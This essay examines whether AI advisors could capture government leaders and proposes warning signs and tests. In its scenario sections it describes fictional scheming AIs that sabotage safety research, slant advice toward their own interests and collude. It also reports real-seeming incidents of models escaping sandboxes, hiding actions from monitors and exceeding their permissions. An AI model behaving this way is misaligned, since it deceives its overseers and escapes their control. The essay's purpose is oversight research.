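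There is less evidence on longer use. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot over four weeks. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more, so the study can't show that heavy use caused the dependence.

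### How far the results carry over to leaders

None of these experiments follows a powerful person through months of daily work with an advisor better than any human. Fang and colleagues come closest to studying such daily use, but their participants were ordinary users and the study lasted four weeks. The Wisconsin judge had real power but a very limited advisor. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions up to ten months later, but participants didn't talk to the persuader in the meantime.

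The finding about speed and volume seems the most likely to apply to leaders. A president has little time, so an advisor that answers every follow-up question immediately will be more useful to him than a department that takes days to reply. He will also have no time to check most of what it tells him. His staff could check the claims for him, but only if they were willing to go through hundreds a day or used a different AI to help.

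Senior officials would probably resist an AI's advice too, at least at first, as the experts did. They are confident in their own judgement and have usually seen a few expensive computer systems fail. It is much less clear whether they would still resist after a year in which the AI was right and they were wrong. The experiments on laypeople suggest that trust can form quickly, but that a visible mistake can undo it.

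Researchers could study this more directly by recruiting retired ministers and senior civil servants to run a simulated government for a few hours a week over six months. Their AI advisor would give excellent advice most of the time, but occasionally it would recommend something clearly against the simulated country's interests and argue for it as skillfully as it argued for its good advice. The researchers would check whether participants caught fewer of these bad recommendations in the sixth month than in the first. This would be a practical version of the counterfactual test for capture.

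The study wouldn't have to be large. If 20 officials each faced four bad recommendations in the first month and four in the last, researchers would have 80 decisions at each point, roughly enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 20% to 40% if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same official would probably be similar, so a careful study might need 30 or 40 officials. To include pressure from rivals, researchers could have two governments compete and let each decide how much to rely on its AI.

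## The predicted warning signs and what had been seen by late 2026

Governments can watch their own officials for the signs of capture that the scenarios describe, without waiting for a six-month experiment. In the scenarios, officials bring the advisor bigger and bigger questions, the AI itself supplies the evidence that it is safe, colleagues stop listening to people who object, and the advice favours the AI's own interests.

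A warning sign is useful only if someone the advisor hasn't won over can see it while there is still time to act. It must also be much more common with a dangerous advisor than with an honest one. Most of the signs meet this second condition poorly, because people also rely on honest advisors and lose patience with those advisors' critics.

### When the signs are due

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives start asking an AI for strategic advice in June 2027, so few warning signs should be visible by late 2026 even if events follow the story's timetable. Progress also appears to be slower than the story predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened in 2025 and puts progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 gives 75%, but the AI Futures Project thinks this gives too much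 weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the predictions.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 26 months between its publication and June 2027 would take 40 months, so executives would first ask for strategic advice around August 2028. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow down and, allowing for this, puts the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates are based on progress in 2025, and progress in 2026 may have been faster or slower.

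Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. One exception that matters for advisors is the size of the leading company's advantage. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the top American companies within about two months of each other, while the scenario has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. None of the 2025 predictions was about leaders taking an AI's advice, so the grading supports the scenario's predictions about technology, though at a slower pace, but doesn't test its predictions about politics. One reader also pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that an AI is aligned until something goes wrong.

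### Reliance

The predicted warning signs are that officials, as they come to rely on an AI advisor, shift from asking it about operations to asking about strategy, accept nearly everything it recommends, and eventually feel unable to work without it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff also begin to say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning all the copies together, much as officials speak of what the Treasury thinks.

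A minister's private secretary or the company that keeps the logs could notice the change in the minister's questions. The minister may not, because each question is only slightly broader than the last. This sign comes early enough to be useful, since the executives in the story start asking about strategy roughly six months before the Cabinet gets access. Distress at losing the advisor comes later, when removing it would already be hard. An office could find out sooner whether it depends on the AI by working without it for one day a month.

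However, an honest and useful advisor would produce all of these signs. Suppose that four in five honest advisors are good enough for officials to accept more than 90% of their recommendations. Perhaps nine in ten scheming advisors would reach that rate, because they take care to propose things officials will like. A president who thinks there is a 20% chance that her advisor is scheming, and then learns that her officials accept more than 90% of its recommendations, should raise her estimate only to 22%.

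Planting mistakes would reveal more. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons among the images of real bags. A cabinet office could slip a plainly bad recommendation into the advisor's briefs every few weeks and see whether the minister catches it. If she approves most of them, she is close to captured, no matter whose aims the advisor serves. The test wouldn't show whether the advisor was honest, though.

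The clearest figures on growing reliance come from the AI company Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates in more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It doesn't yet work entirely without people in any area that Anthropic measured.

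Anthropic based these figures on internal messages and documents, which its own models rated. The models may overrate Claude, so 26% is only approximate, but such a large rise in six months is probably at least partly real. The rise is in research work, which is quite different from telling the company's leaders what to do. In the story's June 2027, OpenBrain's research would slow by only half if all its human researchers left. Anthropic presumably still needs its researchers much more than that.

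The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. A company in this position has an obvious reason to review less carefully. If it did, it would accept a larger share of the AI's code even if the code had not improved.

A study of ordinary users bears more directly on who decides. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models rated whether each conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step on a four-step scale. The two lead authors were at Anthropic when they wrote the study, and the other two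 also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 5,600 showed signs that a user had actually acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. The true rate of such actions is probably higher, because people who regret a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

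The study's scale for dependence closely matches what *AI 2027* predicts for officials. At the second-highest level, a user struggles to function without the AI and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations at this level or above. Some of these users consulted the AI on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

Political questions might carry more risk than the average conversation. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software had a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture. A president's hardest questions are often about whom to trust and what matters most, so they resemble relationship questions more than programming ones.

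Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback, although a change in who gave feedback could explain this. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so if a government asked ministers how much they liked their AI advisor, the ministers most at risk might give it the best scores. They might not complain later either, since most users who acted on false beliefs continued to believe them.

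People also misjudge how much an AI helps them. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AIs, programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but thought they had worked faster. The AI Futures Project admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, because it published its scenario before the study came out. A minister who says her AI advisor saves her hours every day may be making the same mistake.

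Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to live as they want. Similarly, a minister may no longer be able to draft a budget alone, but this matters much less if she can still tell whether the budget reflects her priorities. Counting the tasks she has given up wouldn't show whether she can still do that.

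Members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use chatbots to help write speeches, according to a report that Sharma and colleagues cite. An MP who asks a chatbot what to argue gives up some of that decision, unlike one who only asks for a better opening line, but the two speeches might look much the same.

### Evidence

In *AI 2027*, much of the evidence that the AIs are safe comes from other AIs, and outsiders see little of it. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the models OpenBrain uses internally.

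Any official could ask who ran the safety tests, who wrote the report and who checked it, and would have the answers months before the vote on Agent-4. But a company with an honest AI would also use it for testing, because it is fast and cheap. Heavy use of AI in testing therefore means that the evidence is weak, and officials should ask for better evidence whether or not the AI is honest.

OpenBrain also finds more direct evidence against Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, those copies get better at some safety research, but not at most other tasks. Noise should make a model worse at a task it is trying to do well, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 may have been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the research. Probes, which detect particular kinds of activity inside the model, also suggest that its copies often think about deception and AI takeover,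 sometimes during unrelated work.

An honest AI would rarely do better with noise added, so an improvement is fairly good evidence of dishonesty. But the test requires access to the model itself, which an official outside the company wouldn't have. The probes can also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every one of these alarms is false. In the story, the tests come in time, but the worried researchers still lose the vote.

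According to Anthropic's figures, machines already do much of the checking of its AI agents' work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

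People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the records that a machine had already flagged. With so many agents, there may be no other way to oversee them. But the low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic could find out which by planting misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI also tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. Engineers can confirm any flaw an agent reports, but the absence of further reports is much weaker evidence that no flaws remain, since an agent that wanted to escape could hide a flaw it had found.

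Outside reviewers found other problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The President in *AI 2027* can ask only the company about its AIs. In October 2026, a president could also have asked outside reviewers about the vulnerabilities, but would have had to rely on the company's claim about the patches.

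Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Such access matters more as AIs outgrow the public tests, because evaluators who can't measure an AI from outside will depend more on what the company lets them see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

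### Dissent

In *AI 2027*, the worried researchers are being sidelined long before the vote on Agent-4. By April 2027, OpenBrain generally expects critics to prove their case. In May the government requires security clearances, and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence for fear they might leak. After the vote, new warnings join a "giant pile of urgent memos" that the company is already ignoring.

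The objectors see these signs, and journalists or legislators can learn about them by asking. The signs also appear early, since the sackings begin five months before the vote. But an honest advisor would also have critics, most of whom would lose. A department that adopted a good AI would still reject some memos from worried staff, and people would still tease the colleague who did everything by hand.

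How an organisation treats its critics is a better sign of capture than how often it overrules them. If a researcher claims that an AI is sabotaging safety work, managers can agree on a test to settle the matter and have someone neutral run it. An organisation with an honest advisor loses little by doing this. Sacking the researcher is a much worse sign, although companies also sack people for ordinary leaks.

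In AI 2027, people dismiss the warnings about Agent-5 partly because earlier fears about bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes came to nothing. It is reasonable to give less weight to someone who has often been wrong. But a claim that an advisor's memos always favour the advisor rests on different evidence from a forecast about bioweapons, and anyone with access to the memos can check the claim.

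In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary describes his departure as adding to public anxiety about AI. Days later, several company heads themselves called for a slower pace. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", though two months earlier Axios had described his administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

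This dispute was about how fast companies should build AI. It provides little evidence about what happens to an official who distrusts an advisor that everyone else in the office uses, which is the kind of dissent that matters most for capture. Her colleagues might stop inviting her to meetings, and she might never resign or write an open letter.

### Slanted advice

The most direct sign that an AI advisor has hidden aims is that it plays down arguments against its own interests. A single memo rarely reveals this, so someone would have to look for a pattern across many memos, as the auditors do in the "Diplomacy" scenario. Auditors could catch the pattern in time because they could start checking as soon as officials began using the advisor.

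An honest advisor will also sometimes recommend things that benefit it, such as more computing power for an office that needs it. A slanted advisor will probably do this more often than other good advisors would. Officials can look for the difference by asking several AIs from different companies the same questions. By the end of 2025, the leading American companies' AIs were close enough in capability to make this practical.

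Suppose a president asks her AI advisor and several other advisors 20 questions that affect the AI's own position, such as whether to audit it, replace it or give it control of a weapons system. An honest AI might disagree with most of the others on one question in five, because reasonable advisors differ. One that slants its advice might disagree on half of them. If the disagreements are independent, an honest AI has about a 3% chance of disagreeing on eight or more questions, while a slanted one has about an 87% chance.

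The table compares this with the acceptance rate, again for a president who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that her advisor is scheming.

| What the president finds | Chance if the advisor is honest | Chance if it is scheming | Her 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accept more than 90% of its advice | 80% | 90% | 22% |
| It disagrees with the others on 8 or more of the 20 questions | 3% | 87% | 87% |
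| It disagrees on fewer than 8 | 97% | 13% | 3% |

These figures use invented rates, and a subtler advisor would be much harder to catch. If it disagreed on only 30% of the questions, it would have about a 23% chance of reaching eight disagreements, and a result below eight would lower the president's estimate only from 20% to 17%. She should also ask 20 questions in which her advisor has no stake, such as questions about farm subsidies. If it disagrees as often on those, it is probably just unusual.

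The comparison fails if the other advisors collude with the president's, as the Chinese AI does with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, or share its biases. AIs from three companies might all play down the case for regulating AI companies, so she should ask some human experts as well.

Officials without an independent advisor can compare an AI's answers with each other, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3. To check for self-interest as well as flattery, a minister could ask her advisor about a proposed rule for AI advisors, then ask a fresh copy about an equivalent rule for medical software. However, the two rules would never be exactly equivalent, and a capable scheming AI might realise it was being tested.

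The distortion researchers have found so far mostly favours the user. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs. Most often, the AI was too ready to confirm what the user already thought. The next most common problem was false precision, where the AI gave exact answers about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. This is closer to Agent-3, which takes its user's side on politics, than to Agent-5. But the researchers weren't looking for advice that favoured the AI or its maker, so they could easily have missed it.

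None of the studies, company figures and news reports reviewed here, through late October 2026, documents a case of an AI advisor capturing a leader. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of them examined how a head of government or a minister uses an AI over months, and it would be too early to expect a case on the story's timetable.

### Measures for a whole government

Comparing advisors won't expose anything when none of them has hidden aims, as in gradual disempowerment. For that case, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes ways to measure how much influence people still have. In the economy, researchers could track the share of major company decisions made mainly by AIs, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital.

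In politics, researchers could track how complex laws become and what part AIs play in policymaking, the courts and the security forces. They could also measure how much democratic procedures still influence what governments do. Lobbying and financial regulation need particular attention, because companies can use them to turn economic power into political power, and AIs may come to do much of this work.

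Anyone could measure the complexity of laws, since the texts are public. But laws also get longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and an AI could draft a short, clear law that no minister had thought about. The part AIs play in making policy is a better sign of capture, though outsiders can't see it unless governments disclose it. The influence of elections is the most relevant of the three. If a party wins on a very different programme and policy hardly changes, voters aren't determining policy, but the cause might be the civil service or the bond market rather than AI.

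Governments could adapt the method Anthropic uses to measure AI involvement in its research. The method uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. Outside reviewers could use the scale to rate a sample of each month's government decisions. They would still have trouble with the level at which AI does most of the work and a person supervises, because a minister who studied every draft and one who signed without reading could both get this rating.

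*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how to distinguish AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces them, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. Without answers, a government could have years of good measurements and still not know whether to worry.

Other researchers have concentrated on the AIs. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal for seven indicators of losing control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and changes in the model's behaviour over time. Because all seven describe the AI, a government could watch for them and still not notice that its president had stopped thinking about what she signed.

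Chin and colleagues' account of control suggests looking at her as well. To achieve her goals, she needs to find out what is happening, decide what to do and act. The first step can fail if her information is biased or arrives too late, and she might not notice if her advisor wrote the reports on its own results.

### What went differently from the race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and continues at almost full speed. OpenAI did stop, at least briefly. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It tightened security and blocked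 internet access before resuming on 1 October.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These decisions count against the idea that a company in a race will always ignore warnings, but these warnings were unusually hard to ignore. OpenAI's models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenBrain's committee, by contrast, sees only odd test results that could be false alarms. An advisor that slants its memos doesn't have to break into anything, so OpenAI's response is a poor guide to how a company would react to evidence of slanted advice.

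Company heads also behaved differently from OpenBrain's fictional chief executive, who pretends to be neutral while steering the committee towards continuing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace. Anthropic had already called in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development globally.

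They disagreed about how to do it. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said they should rely on independent evaluators and advisors. Trump responded angrily to Amodei's call for regulation and rejected new rules. In the story, company leaders talk the President out of a pause, whereas in 2026 the President refused a slowdown that a company head had asked for.

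On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls and an external auditor. The accord gives the government much less power than the Oversight Committee has in *AI 2027*, whose members can vote to stop using an AI. An AI advisor would gain less by capturing the people who run such an accord, but those people would also be less able to stop a dangerous advisor. The auditors could still help by asking each company's AI the same questions about AI policy and comparing the answers.
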